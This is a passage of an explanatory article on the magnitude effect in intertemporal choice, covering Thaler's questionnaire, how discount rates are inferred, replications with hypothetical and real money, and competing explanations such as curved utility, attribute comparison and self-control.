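# The magnitude effect: why larger rewards are discounted less steeply

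## What Thaler found and how a discount rate is read from a choice

Discounting means giving a future cost or benefit less weight than the same cost or benefit today. Economists use it to describe how people choose between outcomes at different dates, and governments use it to compare a policy's present costs with its benefits decades later. The magnitude effect is people's tendency to ask for a higher rate of return when waiting for a small sum than when waiting equally long for a large one. The economist Richard Thaler reported it in 1981 after giving a short questionnaire to a few dozen people. It conflicts with the usual practice of applying one constant discount rate to all sums of money.

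### Discount factors and the standard model

A discount factor is the value today of one unit received after a given delay. If a person's discount factor for one year is 0.9, a promise of $1,000 in a year is worth $900 to her today, which is called its present value. If the same factor applies to the following year, the present value of $1,000 in two years is 0.9 × 0.9 × $1,000, or $810. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which the present value must grow to reach the promised amount, in this case about 11.1 percent (1/0.9 − 1). Constant-rate discounting, also called exponential discounting, uses the same rate for every period, however far off.

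Paul Samuelson built this idea into a general model of choice over time in a five-page article of 1937. His discounted utility model applies the discount factor to utility, a number that stands for how well off a person is in a given period, and only indirectly to money. In the notation that Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002) use in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, slightly simplified, a stream of yearly consumption c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on has the value

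U = u(c₀) + D·u(c₁) + D²·u(c₂) + …, with D = 1/(1 + ρ),

where u turns consumption into utility and ρ is the discount rate. Nineteenth-century writers had explained impatience by several separate motives, among them the discomfort of self-denial and the uncertainty of life. Samuelson's formula packs all of them into ρ. The same ρ also has to serve for every kind of consumption. If it did not, Frederick and colleagues remark, one would have to speak of "banana time preference" and "vacation time preference" instead of time preference as such.

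Samuelson did not claim that the model described how people actually behave. He thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximize a sum of this form, and he rejected any link between the utility in his formula and welfare. Economists still adopted the model quickly, partly because it was simple and resembled compound interest. In 1960 Tjalling Koopmans added to its standing by deriving it from a set of plausible-looking axioms, though he did not claim it was realistic either.

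### From a choice to a rate

Researchers infer ρ from people's choices because they can't observe it directly. A person who takes $100 today over $110 in a year shows only that her rate for that year is above 10 percent. Researchers can narrow the range by raising the later sum step by step until she chooses to wait. A quicker method is to ask her what sum in a year would be exactly as attractive as $100 now. If she can answer accurately, that one answer gives her rate.

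Calculating a discount rate from the answer requires an assumption about utility. *Discounting Behavior and the Magnitude Effect* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2013) defines the discount factor as the number D for which the utility of the sooner sum equals D times the utility of the later sum. Much of the experimental literature then treats utility as proportional to money, so that twice the dollars bring twice the utility. D is then the sooner sum divided by the later one, and the corresponding rate is the implied discount rate. Utility may well not be proportional to money, in which case the implied rate differs from ρ, and this possibility matters for explaining the magnitude effect. The calculations below follow the literature and use the sums of money directly.

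### Thaler's questions and the one-year answers

In *Some Empirical Evidence on Dynamic Inconsistency*, Thaler asked people, mostly students, to imagine they had won money in a lottery and could take it now or wait. They stated how much they would want later to make waiting just as attractive. Three groups answered questions about gains, each with its own combination of three sums and three delays.

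| Sums available now | Delays |
|---|---|
| $15, $250, $3,000 | 3 months, 1 year, 3 years |
| $75, $250, $1,200 | 6 months, 1 year, 5 years |
| $15, $250, $3,000 | 1 month, 1 year, 10 years |

Thaler also asked about losses, using a traffic ticket that people could pay at once or later. The discount rates he calculated from those answers were much lower than the rates for gains. All the choices were hypothetical. Andersen and colleagues say the sample was about 60 students and note that Thaler reported median answers without tests of statistical significance.

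The best-known numbers come from the group asked about delays of three months, one year and three years. To wait one year, the median respondent wanted $60 instead of $15 now, $350 instead of $250, and $4,000 instead of $3,000. The extra amount rose with the size of the sum, from $45 to $100 to $1,000, but fell as a share of it, from 300% to 40% to about 33%.

| Sum now | Matching sum in a year | Discount factor | Rate, continuous compounding | Simple yearly rate |
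|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $60 | 0.25 | 139% | 300% |
| $250 | $350 | 0.71 | 34% | 40% |
| $3,000 | $4,000 | 0.75 | 29% | 33% |

Both columns of rates are calculated from the same answers. The simple yearly rate is the gain divided by the starting sum, so a gain of $45 on $15 is 300 percent. Continuous compounding assumes that interest accrues at every instant and immediately begins to earn interest itself. The rate r then satisfies 15 × eʳ = 60, so r = ln(60/15) = 1.386, or 139 percent. Similarly, ln(350/250) gives 34 percent and ln(4,000/3,000) gives 29 percent. Frederick and colleagues print these continuously compounded rates. Daily compounding, the convention that Andersen and colleagues cite, gives the same results to the nearest percent.

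The choice of compounding convention hardly matters at ordinary interest rates, but it matters a great deal at the rates people reveal for small sums. One group wanted $20 in a month in place of $15 now, which is 345 percent a year with continuous compounding and more than 3,000 percent with annual compounding. The convention also changes the apparent size of the magnitude effect. In the table, the rate for $15 is nearly five times the rate for $3,000 with continuous compounding and nine times with annual compounding. The formula 1/(1 + rate) recovers the discount factor only from an annually compounded rate. It gives the correct 0.25 from 300 percent, but 0.42 from the equivalent continuous rate of 139 percent. Under both conventions, the rate falls as the sum grows, and nearly all of the fall comes between $15 and $250.

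A constant rate applied directly to money cannot produce this pattern. If a sum m now matches a sum M in a year, then m = D × M, where D is the discount factor, and the ratio M/m equals 1/D whatever the size of m. A person with a discount factor of 0.25 would want $1,000 for waiting on $250 and $12,000 for waiting on $3,000, but the median answers were $350 and $4,000. A person with the factor of 0.75 that fits the largest sum would have been content with $20 for waiting on $15, but the median answer was $60.

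The exact figures deserve little weight. Andersen and colleagues list the one-year rates from all three groups, and the less-quoted ones are less consistent. In the group that began with $75, the rate fell as expected, but much less steeply, from 98 percent for that sum to 69 percent for $1,200. All three groups were asked about $250, and their one-year rates for it were 34, 69 and 120 percent, a more than threefold difference for the same question. This may reflect the other questions each group was answering, or only the small number of people behind each median (perhaps twenty). Either way, it would be a mistake to compare a small sum from one group with a large sum from another, and the drop from 139 to 29 percent is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The direction has held in most later studies that varied the size of the reward.

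### Rates that vary with amount and rates that vary with delay

Thaler's data contain another departure from constant-rate discounting, which is easy to confuse with the magnitude effect because the implied rate falls in both. The magnitude effect appears when the sum changes and the delay stays at one year, while this one appears when the delay changes and the sum stays at $15. *Exponential discounting anomalies* reports that the same group's median answers were $30 after three months, $60 after one year and $100 after three years, which imply rates of 277, 139 and 63 percent.

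Here too, a constant rate would have led to very different answers. Someone who wants $15 to double in three months, and who discounts every later quarter at the same rate, would want $240 after a year and $61,440 after three. The median answer for three years was $100. In the group with the widest spread of delays, the median answers for $15 were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, the same amount that another group wanted after three.

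Frederick and colleagues break that last set of answers into stages, which makes the decline easier to see. Growth from $15 to $20 in the first month implies a yearly rate of 345 percent. The rate is 100 percent from $20 to $50 over the next eleven months, and 7.7 percent from $50 to $100 over the following nine years. Declining-rate discounting, which many writers call hyperbolic discounting, means that the rate falls as the delay grows.

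A declining rate does not explain the magnitude effect. It changes the discount factor for one year relative to the factor for ten, but each delay still has only one factor, which applies equally to $15 and $3,000. Any model in which only delay affects the rate therefore implies that the three sums in the table above have equal rates at a given delay. The rate cannot depend only on the sum either, because the three rates for $15 differ.

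It is not certain why Thaler's rates fell as the delay grew, because all his waits began at the present, so a longer wait was also a longer interval. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment by Daniel Read (2001) that separated the two by asking about a 24-month interval and then about the three eight-month intervals inside it. The rates for the three shorter intervals were roughly equal, however far off they began, but the rate for the whole 24 months was lower than those three rates together implied. People seem to discount more in total over a period when it is divided into shorter intervals. This could partly explain Thaler's $15 answers, but it could not explain the differences he found between sums, because he compared those over the same one-year interval.

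The title of Thaler's paper refers to dynamic inconsistency, a separate issue in which a person's later preferences overturn her earlier ones. In Thaler's example, some people might take one apple today over two tomorrow, but nobody would choose one apple in a year over two apples in a year and a day. Someone who prefers the two apples a year ahead but would take the single apple once the year had passed is dynamically inconsistent. Discounting utility at a constant rate rules this out as long as the person's tastes and discount rate stay the same, because moving both dates by the same interval leaves the comparison unchanged.

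Rates that depend on the sum can produce the same kind of switch without any decline over time. Suppose someone discounts $100 by a constant factor of 0.7 a year and $150 by a constant factor of 0.8. Offered $100 now or $150 in three years, she takes the $100, since the larger sum is worth only about $77 to her. If both payments are five years further away, the $100 is worth about $17 and the $150 about $25, so she prefers to wait for the $150. Such a switch is therefore weak evidence for declining rates unless the experimenter has accounted for the difference in size.

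Thaler questioned people only once, so he did not observe anyone changing their mind. Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, object to the common practice of inferring dynamic inconsistency from discount rates collected at one point in time. A proper test has to measure the same person's discounting again later. The objection applies more to the phrase "dynamic inconsistency" in the title of Thaler's paper than to the magnitude effect, which concerns how people value different sums on the same day.

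People who show the effect do not usually think they have made a mistake. Frederick and colleagues say this about departures from the discounted utility model in general. They contrast these with many of the better-known anomalies in choices under risk, where people often violate a principle they accept. Someone who asks for $60 in a year instead of $15 now, and $4,000 in a year instead of $3,000 now, can compare the two answers and stand by both.

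## How well the effect replicates and how large it is

### Hypothetical sums

In 1989 Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil asked 204 economics and finance students questions like Thaler's, using four sums and delays of six months to four years. For the six-month delay, a literature review by Andersen and colleagues lists average yearly discount rates of 46 percent for $40, 32 percent for $200, 29 percent for $1,000 and 19 percent for $5,000. The rate fell with each larger sum, though the rate for the smallest sum was much lower than in Thaler's data.

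Because hypothetical money costs an experimenter nothing, some researchers have tested a much wider range of amounts. Raineri and Rachlin (1993) gave 120 psychology students choices involving $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and found discount rates of 54, 29 and 11 percent for a one-year delay. Green, Myerson and McFadden (1997) found six-month rates of 50 percent for $100, 19 percent for $2,000 and 10 percent for $25,000, though from only 20 students. Both teams adjusted their offers step by step, so the effect does not depend on asking people to name a matching sum themselves.

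The effect still appears in recent work. Wan, Myerson and colleagues (2026), in *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards*, tested 596 American adults aged 20 to 80 with hypothetical rewards of $150, $2,500 and $30,000, delayed by one month to ten years. A participant might first choose between $2,500 in a year and $1,250 now. If she chose to wait, the next offer was $1,875 now, and six such choices gave a close estimate of what the delayed sum was worth to her. The researchers then plotted the share of its value that each reward kept as the delay grew and measured the area under the curve, which is larger for people who discount less. In all four age groups, the area was larger for larger rewards. Careless answers are unlikely to explain this, because the researchers had already excluded 257 people who failed attention checks such as a choice between $150 now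 and $75 now.

The evidence on working people is thinner. In *A systematic review of delay discounting among workers*, Escobar and Vega Valero (2026) count the magnitude effect among the consistent findings of 16 studies, whose participants included soldiers, waitresses and managers. But only four of the studies reported it. Most of the others did not vary the reward amount, and all the rewards were hypothetical.

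### Real money

Holcomb and Nelson (1992) used real money because people lose nothing by answering a hypothetical question badly. They paid each of 101 business students according to one of the student's 41 choices, picked at random. When waiting earned 3 percent a day, 41 percent of the students chose to wait a week for their money if $5 was at stake, and 79 percent did if $17 was at stake.

Kirby (1997) had people bid their own cash for $10 or $20 to be delivered between one and 29 days later. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so it was best to bid exactly what the delayed money was worth to you. Among 24 students, the bids implied average discount rates of 5.6 percent a day for $10 and 3.6 percent a day for $20. In two further samples, mostly of non-students, the daily rates for $10 and $20 were 2.4 and 1.4 percent in one and 3.5 and 2.4 percent in the other.

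Andersen and colleagues convert the student rates into yearly rates of about 43 billion percent for $10 and 40 million percent for $20, and note that the first is over 1,000 times the second. Nearly all of that gap comes from compounding over a year, though nobody in the experiment waited longer than 29 days. The daily rate for $10 was about one and a half times the rate for $20.

In an experiment by Halevy (2012), 149 students chose between payments a week apart. On average, they began to prefer waiting when the later payment was $10.59 rather than $10, or $103.70 rather than $100, which implies discount rates of 5.9 and 3.7 percent a week. Andersen and colleagues point out that Halevy reported no formal test of the difference, and that the earlier studies with real money used only small sums, up to about $100.

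### The Danish experiment

Andersen and colleagues used larger payments and recruited a representative sample of adult Danes. In 2009 they offered 89 people choices based on 1,500 kroner (roughly $300) and another 109 people choices based on 3,000 kroner (roughly $600). Each person made 40 choices between a sum now and a larger one two weeks to a year later, and had a 10 percent chance of being paid for one of them. Everyone also chose between lotteries, so the researchers could estimate how quickly utility rises with money and calculate a discount rate for utility as well as for money.

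| Estimate | Mean, 1,500 kr | Mean, 3,000 kr | Median, 1,500 kr | Median, 3,000 kr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility proportional to money | 26.1% | 24.9% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| Corrected for utility, results section | 13.6% | 11.9% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Corrected for utility, conclusion | 11.3% | 7.9% | 4.2% | 3.5% |

The accepted manuscript thus contains two sets of corrected rates for the same comparison. The mean rate falls by 1.7 percentage points in the results section and by 3.4 in the introduction and conclusion. The abstract of the published article, *Discounting Behaviour and the Magnitude Effect* (2013), describes the effect as statistically significant but "much smaller than is claimed". It gives no rates, so it does not resolve the discrepancy.

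Even the direction of the effect is less certain than one might assume from a "significant" result. In the results section, the median discount rate is slightly higher for the larger sum, and Andersen and colleagues consider the median the better summary because a minority of very impatient people pull up the mean. The raw choices are also mixed. When waiting earned between 10 and 45 percent a year, the people offered 3,000 kroner took the sooner payment more often than those offered 1,500, which is the opposite of the magnitude effect.

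The sums also differ only by a factor of two, while the largest sum in Benzion's study was 125 times the smallest. Such different ranges can be compared by the proportional fall in the discount rate each time the sum doubles. In Benzion's study, the rate fell from 46 percent at $40 to 19 percent at $5,000. That range is almost exactly seven doublings, so the rate fell by an average of 12 percent per doubling. The table applies the same calculation to the other studies. It uses the Danish means that treat utility as proportional to money, because the other rates rest on that assumption.

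| Study | Money | Sums compared | Rates | Fall per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raineri and Rachlin | Hypothetical | $100 and $1 million | 54% and 11% a year | 11% |
| Benzion and colleagues | Hypothetical | $40 and $5,000 | 46% and 19% a year | 12% |
| Green, Myerson and McFadden | Hypothetical | $100 and $25,000 | 50% and 10% a year | 18% |
| Halevy | Real | $10 and $100 | 5.9% and 3.7% a week | 13% |
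| Kirby, students | Real | $10 and $20 | 5.6% and 3.6% a day | 36% |
| Andersen and colleagues | Real | 1,500 and 3,000 kroner | 26.1% and 24.9% a year | 5% |

Doubling the sum lowered the Danes' mean discount rate from 26 percent to about 25. If they had responded to size as Benzion's students did, it would have fallen to about 23. The Danish effect is smaller than in the other studies, but the gap is much narrower than a comparison with Kirby's yearly rates suggests. These figures are rough, since the delays differ and the rate rarely falls evenly across a range of sums. Still, an effect of 10 to 20 percent per doubling is easy to miss in an experiment that doubles the sum only once and gives the two sums to different people.

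### How many people switch

An international team gave 13,629 people in 61 countries a set of hypothetical choices and found the magnitude anomaly in only 13.8 percent of participants. The choices that tested for it used a small sum, about a tenth of the country's average monthly household income, and a large sum, about a full month's. Americans chose between $500 now and $550 in a year, and then between $5,000 now and $5,500 in a year. Someone who takes the $500 now but waits for the $5,500 shows the anomaly, because the return on waiting is 10 percent both times.

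The rate a person requires to wait can fall a long way without changing her choice. Suppose four people want 60, 20, 14 and 8 percent to wait a year for the smaller sum, and 30, 12, 8 and 5 percent for the larger. All four discount the larger sum less, and their average rate drops from 25.5 percent to about 14. But if they are offered 10 percent, only the third person, whose rate falls from 14 to 8, changes her choice. The first two take the money now both times, and the fourth waits both times. Thaler's median respondent, who wanted 40 percent on $250 and 33 percent on $3,000, would not have switched at 10 percent either.

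The number of switches therefore depends heavily on the offer. At Holcomb and Nelson's 3 percent a day, many students were close to undecided, so the share willing to wait a week rose by 38 percentage points between $5 and $17. Finer measures of each person's valuations also show the effect in far more people. *On Four Types of Devaluation of Outcomes Due to Their Costs* (Białaszek, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2019) measured how steeply 160 adults discounted a small and a large delayed reward. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations. If the differences were roughly normally distributed, about five people in six discounted the larger reward less steeply.

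So 13.8 percent is a poor estimate of how many people have lower discount rates for larger sums. It isn't a strict minimum either, since people answering at random will sometimes switch in the expected direction. Still, multiplying a modest offer by ten leaves most people's choices unchanged. Differences between countries accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in who switched.

### Rounding and the fixed cost of waiting

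Kirby's rates fell unusually fast between two very small sums, possibly because people want a flat amount for waiting, whatever the size of the reward. Someone who asks for an extra $1 to delay $10 by 30 days wants a return of 10 percent in a month, or 116 percent a year by the daily compounding that Andersen and colleagues use. On $100, the same $1 is 1 percent in a month, or 12 percent a year. If she asks for $1 whatever the delay, her annual rate for $10 also drops from 1,178 percent at three days to 19 percent at 181 days. A flat charge for waiting would therefore produce both a magnitude effect and declining-rate discounting.

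Rounding can make people appear to want a flat premium for waiting. Suppose a person discounts at 10 percent a year, and a questionnaire asks what sum in two weeks would match $10 now. The exact answer is $10.04. Answering $10 would mean she wants nothing for waiting, so she rounds up to $11, which implies a rate of 249 percent. For $70, the exact answer is $70.27, and she rounds up to $71, which implies a rate of 37 percent. Andersen and colleagues chose large sums partly to avoid this problem. They had reason to worry, because in an earlier experiment, reported in Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter's *Present-bias, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, and fixed costs* (2009), 95.6 percent of the 1,620 answers were in whole dollars.

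Rounding distorts results most when people write in their own answers about small sums and short delays. It cannot explain the choices of Holcomb and Nelson's students, who only had to pick one of two stated payments. *Percent framing attenuates the magnitude effect in a preference-matching task*, by Anvari, Verdes and Marchiori, however, found a weaker effect when the premium for waiting was framed as a percentage. One would expect this if some people otherwise think in dollars and give too little weight to the size of the sum.

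Benhabib and colleagues treat the flat premium as a real preference. In their model, a payment of y dollars after a delay t is worth

y × d(t) − b

today, where d(t) is an ordinary discount factor for the delay and b is a fixed cost that applies to any payment not made at once. Dividing by y gives an overall discount factor of d(t) − b/y, which rises with the sum because the cost is spread over more dollars. With b at $4 and a delay so short that d(t) is almost 1, a promise of $10 is worth about $6 now and a promise of $100 about $96. The discount factors are 0.6 and 0.96.

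One study tested a model with a fixed cost of delay on 27 New York University students, using sums up to $100 and delays of three days to six months. When the students stated what later sum would match a given sum today, the estimated fixed cost averaged about $4. When they stated what sum today would match a later one, it averaged about $2. Adding a cost proportional to the payment improved the model's fit only slightly.

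The $4 figure is doubtful. The experimenters set an upper limit on each answer about later sums, and seven of the 27 students gave the maximum every time. The estimates for six students are identical at $5.38, the highest in the group, and presumably reflect the limits more than any cost of waiting. Benhabib and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may have influenced these seven students, and they urge caution about sums above $100.

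Experiments with a front-end delay, in which even the sooner payment comes after a wait, provide a more direct test. Both payments then carry the fixed cost, so if that cost explains the magnitude effect, the effect should disappear. Andersen and colleagues also offered choices in which the sooner payment came after 30 days. The mean discount rates were 15.1 percent for the smaller sum and 14.2 percent for the larger. They report that this difference is statistically significant and that the fixed-cost model cannot explain it. The medians were nearly the same, at 10.7 and 10.6 percent, so this is weak evidence by itself. Sun and Potters provide stronger evidence in *Magnitude Effect in Intertemporal Allocation Tasks*, where they found an effect that did not depend on whether the sooner payment was immediate.

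A flat premium could survive this test if people demanded it for accepting the later of any two dates. Scholten, Walters and colleagues propose such a "time bias" in *The Unified Tradeoff Model*, with the example of a person who wants $5 for any longer wait, however short. But a premium of a few dollars cannot explain the effect for large sums. Four dollars is only 0.2 percent of $2,000, yet in the study by Green, Myerson and McFadden the six-month rate fell from 19 percent for $2,000 to 10 percent for $25,000. The evidence on large sums comes from hypothetical choices, which is a real weakness, but it suggests that flat premiums and rounding inflate the effect for small sums and are not its only cause.

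### Losses, animals and risky rewards

The effect is much less reliable for losses. Hardisty (2011), in *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, reports that it disappears or reverses when people choose when to pay, and attributes this to dread. Many people dislike waiting to make a payment and would rather pay $10 today than $10 next year, which implies a negative discount rate. With a large bill, the advantage of keeping the money for another year can outweigh the wish to get the payment over with, and the rate then rises with the size of the loss. Scholten and colleagues describe later experiments by Hardisty and others in which the average rate for losses went from negative to positive as the amounts grew.

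Older studies did not all find this. In an experiment with 77 students, Chapman (1996) found the usual pattern of lower discount rates for larger amounts, with one-year rates of roughly 60 percent for a loss of $500 and 25 percent for losses of $1,500 and $4,500. Scholten and colleagues suggest that such discrepancies arise because most researchers assumed that everyone prefers to pay later, and so gave participants no way to show that they would rather pay at once.

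The evidence from animals is sparse. In *Discounting of delayed food rewards in pigeons and rats*, Green, Myerson and colleagues (2004) offered pigeons between 5 and 32 food pellets and rats between 5 and 20, after delays of one to 32 seconds. Both species discounted delayed food along a curve similar to the one that fits human choices about money, but neither showed a reliable magnitude effect. These ranges are narrower than those in the human studies, so a modest effect could have gone undetected. The question may also be less settled than this result suggests, since *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* refers to the effect "as observed in humans and animals".

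When a reward is uncertain instead of delayed, the pattern reverses. Wan and colleagues asked another 592 adults to choose between a certain sum and a chance of winning $150, $2,500 or $30,000. The larger the prize, the smaller the fraction of it that people would accept for certain instead of gambling. Białaszek and colleagues found both patterns in the same 160 people, with a reversed effect of 0.60 standard deviations for uncertain rewards. People also discounted larger sums less steeply when they had to work for the money, for example by climbing to the eleventh floor, and more steeply when they had to share it with strangers. A general tendency to take large sums more seriously would not produce these differences, so an explanation of the magnitude effect has to account for why larger rewards make people more tolerant of delay but less tolerant of risk.

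## Proposed explanations and the tests between them

### Curved utility

Most of the implied discount rates above are calculated by assuming that utility is proportional to money. Economists usually assume instead that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In its ordinary form, this assumption predicts that larger rewards will be discounted more steeply, which is the opposite of the magnitude effect.

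Scholten and Read (2010), in *The Psychology of Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, set out how the discounted utility model treats a single reward. A person adds the reward to her background consumption, meaning whatever she would consume anyway, and then works out how much utility it adds. Suppose her background consumption is $1,000 in each period, her utility is the logarithm of consumption and her discount factor is 0.9. A sum x now then matches a later sum X when

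ln(1,000 + x) − ln(1,000) = 0.9 × [ln(1,000 + X) − ln(1,000)].

The later sum that matches $10 now is $11.12, an implied discount rate of 11 percent. The later sum that matches $1,000 now is about $1,160, a rate of 16 percent. Diminishing utility reduces the value of the later sum more because that sum is larger, and this matters most when the sums are large relative to background consumption.

Whether the implied discount rate rises or falls with the amount depends on the elasticity of value, the percentage by which subjective value rises when the amount rises by one percent. If elasticity is constant, as when value is a fixed power of the amount, the implied rate is the same for all amounts. In the logarithmic example, elasticity falls from almost 1 at $10 to 0.72 at $1,000, so the implied rate rises. The magnitude effect is a fall in the rate as amounts grow, so it requires elasticity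 to rise with the amount.

In *Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1992) attributed the effect to the shape of the value function. In their model, people value gains and losses as changes from a reference point and do not add them to background consumption. One function that produces the effect for gains is v(x) = √x + x/100, even though each extra dollar adds less value than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.9, $100 now matches about $121 later, and $10,000 matches about $11,500, so the implied rate drops from 21 to 15 percent.

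Published papers have made mistakes about whether the elasticity rises or falls. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami (2005), in *A Note On The Loewenstein-Prelec Theory Of Intertemporal Choice*, argued that it had to fall, then withdrew the point in a *Corrigendum* (2008). Scholten and Read found a reversed inequality sign in the original article. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and l'Haridon (2013), in *Sign-dependence in intertemporal choice*, recommend an exponential function for gains, 1 − e^(−μx), on the ground that its elasticity rises, but the elasticity of this function falls.

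The function v(x) = x + x², whose elasticity rises from 1 towards 2, provides a simple check. The values of 1 and 2 are 2 and 6, a ratio of one third. Multiplying both amounts by ten gives values of 110 and 420, a ratio of about 0.26. Someone who is indifferent between 1 now and 2 later will therefore choose 20 later over 10 now, which is the magnitude effect. The function confirms the direction of the effect but is unrealistic, because it makes each extra dollar worth more than the last. *Increasing elasticity of the value function in the Loewenstein-Prelec theory* contains a proof that the elasticity in their model lies between zero and one.

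Rising elasticity can reproduce the effect, but only with an implausible amount of curvature. Noor (2011), in *Intertemporal choice and the magnitude effect*, argues against such explanations with a calibration theorem, which works out what else a curved function would imply if it fitted the data. Thaler's median answers illustrate the difficulty with simpler arithmetic. If one discount factor applies to every sum, the value of $15 is the same fraction of the value of $60 as the value of $3,000 is of the value of $4,000. With diminishing marginal value, that fraction must be at least three quarters, so quadrupling the prize from $15 to $60 adds no more than a third to its value. If the same function applied to gambles, someone who gave these answers would prefer $15 for certain to a 70 percent chance of $60.

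Evidence from gambles also conflicts with the idea that the elasticity rises with the amount. If it did, people would value a gamble for a large prize at a larger fraction of the prize than a gamble for a small one at the same odds, so they would become less averse to risk as prizes grew. Wan and colleagues and Białaszek and colleagues found the reverse. Using one value function for delay and another for risk avoids the conflict, but the function for delay is then no longer a general measure of what money is worth to a person.

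### A discount factor that depends on the reward

Noor instead keeps the utility function unchanged and lets the discount factor vary with the size of the reward. Each reward has a constant discount rate, but larger rewards have lower rates. This also makes implied rates fall with delay, because when people state what later sum would match $15, they name larger sums for longer delays, and those larger sums have lower rates. Noor shows that the model includes hyperbolic discounting as a special case. The model describes the magnitude effect compactly, but it assumes that discounting depends on reward size and doesn't explain why.

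In 2017 Stein Holden and John Quiggin proposed that people take more background consumption into account when more money is at stake. This could explain the magnitude effect while keeping a constant discount factor and ordinary diminishing utility. Someone offered $10 may think only about today's spending, while someone offered $1,000 thinks about her finances over several months. In the logarithmic example, suppose she adds the $10 to $10 of background consumption and the $1,000 to $10,000. She would then want $11.60 later instead of $10, a rate of 16 percent, and about $1,117 instead of $1,000, a rate of under 12 percent, so the original pattern reverses and the larger reward is discounted less steeply.

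Holden and Quiggin applied this idea to choices by farmers in Malawi, and the magnitude effect disappeared once they let background consumption grow with the stakes. But they did not observe how much consumption the farmers had in mind. Researchers can fit many patterns by adjusting a quantity they haven't observed, so the result shows little more than that the explanation is possible. A better test needs choices that separate the curvature of utility from the discount rate.

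### Comparing dollars as well as percentages

The explanations so far assume that people value each option separately and choose the more valuable one. Scholten and Read argue that people compare the options directly, weighing how much more money they would get against how much longer they would wait. In one of their surveys, 196 people chose between $100 in 19 months and $118 in 22 months, and between $100 in 16 months and $136 in 22 months. Sixty percent took the earlier payment in the first choice, and 62 percent took the later one in the second.

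This is hard to explain if people value each option separately. The second choice combines two steps, each a three-month wait for an extra $18. If discount rates are constant or decline with delay, anyone who refuses to wait from month 19 to month 22 for the first extra $18 should also refuse to wait from month 16 to month 19 for it. If each extra dollar is worth no more than the last, they should be no more willing to wait for the second $18. Yet many people who turned down one step accepted both together.

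A magnitude effect follows if people pay attention to the difference in dollars between the two rewards. Read, Frederick and Scholten (2012), in *DRIFT*, point out that doubling both amounts in a choice between $100 and $110 raises the reward for waiting from $10 to $20 but leaves the interest rate at 10 percent. The effect should therefore shrink when the wording directs attention to percentages. They tested this with hypothetical choices between taking a sum now, either $700 or $70,000, and receiving more after one to ten years, with the same underlying returns for both sums. Some participants saw the extra dollars, others the yearly interest rate or the total percentage gain. The table gives the share of patient choices for $70,000 minus the share for $700, in percentage points.

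| Participants | Dollar amounts | Total percentage | Yearly interest rate | Dollars and yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 373 | 34 | – | 16 | – |
| 630 | 35 | 21 | 12 | – |
| 219 | 35 | – | 13 | 23 |

Showing people the yearly rate of return removed between half and two thirds of the effect. In the first experiment, most of the change was in choices about the smaller sum. With a one-year delay, people chose to wait in 45 percent of choices about $700 when they saw the rate, and in about 23 percent when they saw dollars. For $70,000, the figures were 61 and 54 percent. An 8 percent return on $700 is only $56, which may not seem worth a year's wait unless it is described as 8 percent.

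With large sums and long delays, the interest-rate wording had the opposite effect, making people less patient. In the third experiment, 72 percent of choices about $70,000 over ten years were patient when people saw dollar amounts, but 52 percent were when they saw the interest rate. Read and colleagues do not think any of the wordings reveals a person's true discount rate.

Anvari and colleagues extended the result to losses and to questions in which people name their own premium. A similar pattern occurs in tipping, which involves no delay. Green, Myerson and Schneiderman reported in 2003 that people tip a smaller percentage as the bill grows. This suggests that part of the magnitude effect comes from how people handle amounts and percentages in general.

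Attention to the dollar gain cannot be the whole explanation, because people who saw only an interest rate still waited more often for the large sum, by 12 to 16 percentage points. Some may have worked out the dollars themselves, but the experiments can't show how many. Gambles are again a problem. A larger prize also increases the dollar gain from gambling, so attention to that gain alone should make people more willing to take the risk.

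### Self-control and mental effort

Another group of explanations starts from the idea that people think harder when more is at stake. Ballard and colleagues' *More Is Meaningful* (2017) describes three studies of self-control. In the first, brain scans showed more activity in frontal areas associated with self-control when decisions were difficult, and the increase was greater for large rewards. In the second, hungrier people showed a smaller magnitude effect because they were less patient about large rewards. The third, described in ASU News' *ASU researchers gain new insight into self-control using neuroimaging* (2017), asked people to imagine winning a raffle prize of between $20 and $2,000. They could take the money at once or name a sum that would make waiting a month equally attractive. In half the design, people had to justify their answer in two or three sentences. Those who did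 so were more patient about small sums, which reduced the magnitude effect.

The last result fits the idea that people already deliberate about $2,000 but need a prompt to deliberate about $20. It also fits attribute comparison, because people who have to justify turning down a good return on $20 may notice the return for the first time.

Ballard, Aydogan and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Evidence for the Dependence of the Magnitude Effect*, applied 15 minutes of magnetic pulses to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area associated with self-control, to temporarily dampen its activity. The 27 participants then made hypothetical choices about sums of around $20 and around $2,000. Compared with a sham treatment and with an earlier session, the pulses made people less patient about the large sums but had little effect on their choices about the small ones. The magnitude effect shrank in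 26 of the 27 participants.

Ballard and colleagues regard this as evidence against curved utility. They reason that the pulses disrupt self-control without changing how much people value money, so if the effect came from valuation, the pulses should have affected choices about large and small sums alike. This assumes that the brain handles self-control and valuation separately. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that, because the pulses also seemed to weaken a separate effect of wording that the team had expected them to leave unchanged, although only in comparison with the earlier session.

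*Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice* (Gershman and Bhui, 2020) turns the idea of effort into a formula. It builds on a model by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson in which people cannot picture the future clearly but have no preference for earlier rewards. The derivation has four steps.

1. Before thinking about a particular reward, a person expects its value to be around zero, with variance σᵤ². Imagining the reward gives her a noisy estimate s, and the variance of the noise is σₑ² × t, which grows with the delay t.
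2. She combines the estimate with her prior expectation by Bayes' rule. Her best guess is s/(1 + kt), where k = σₑ²/σᵤ². The noisier her imagination, the closer the guess is to zero. This is a hyperbolic discount curve, although she is not impatient.
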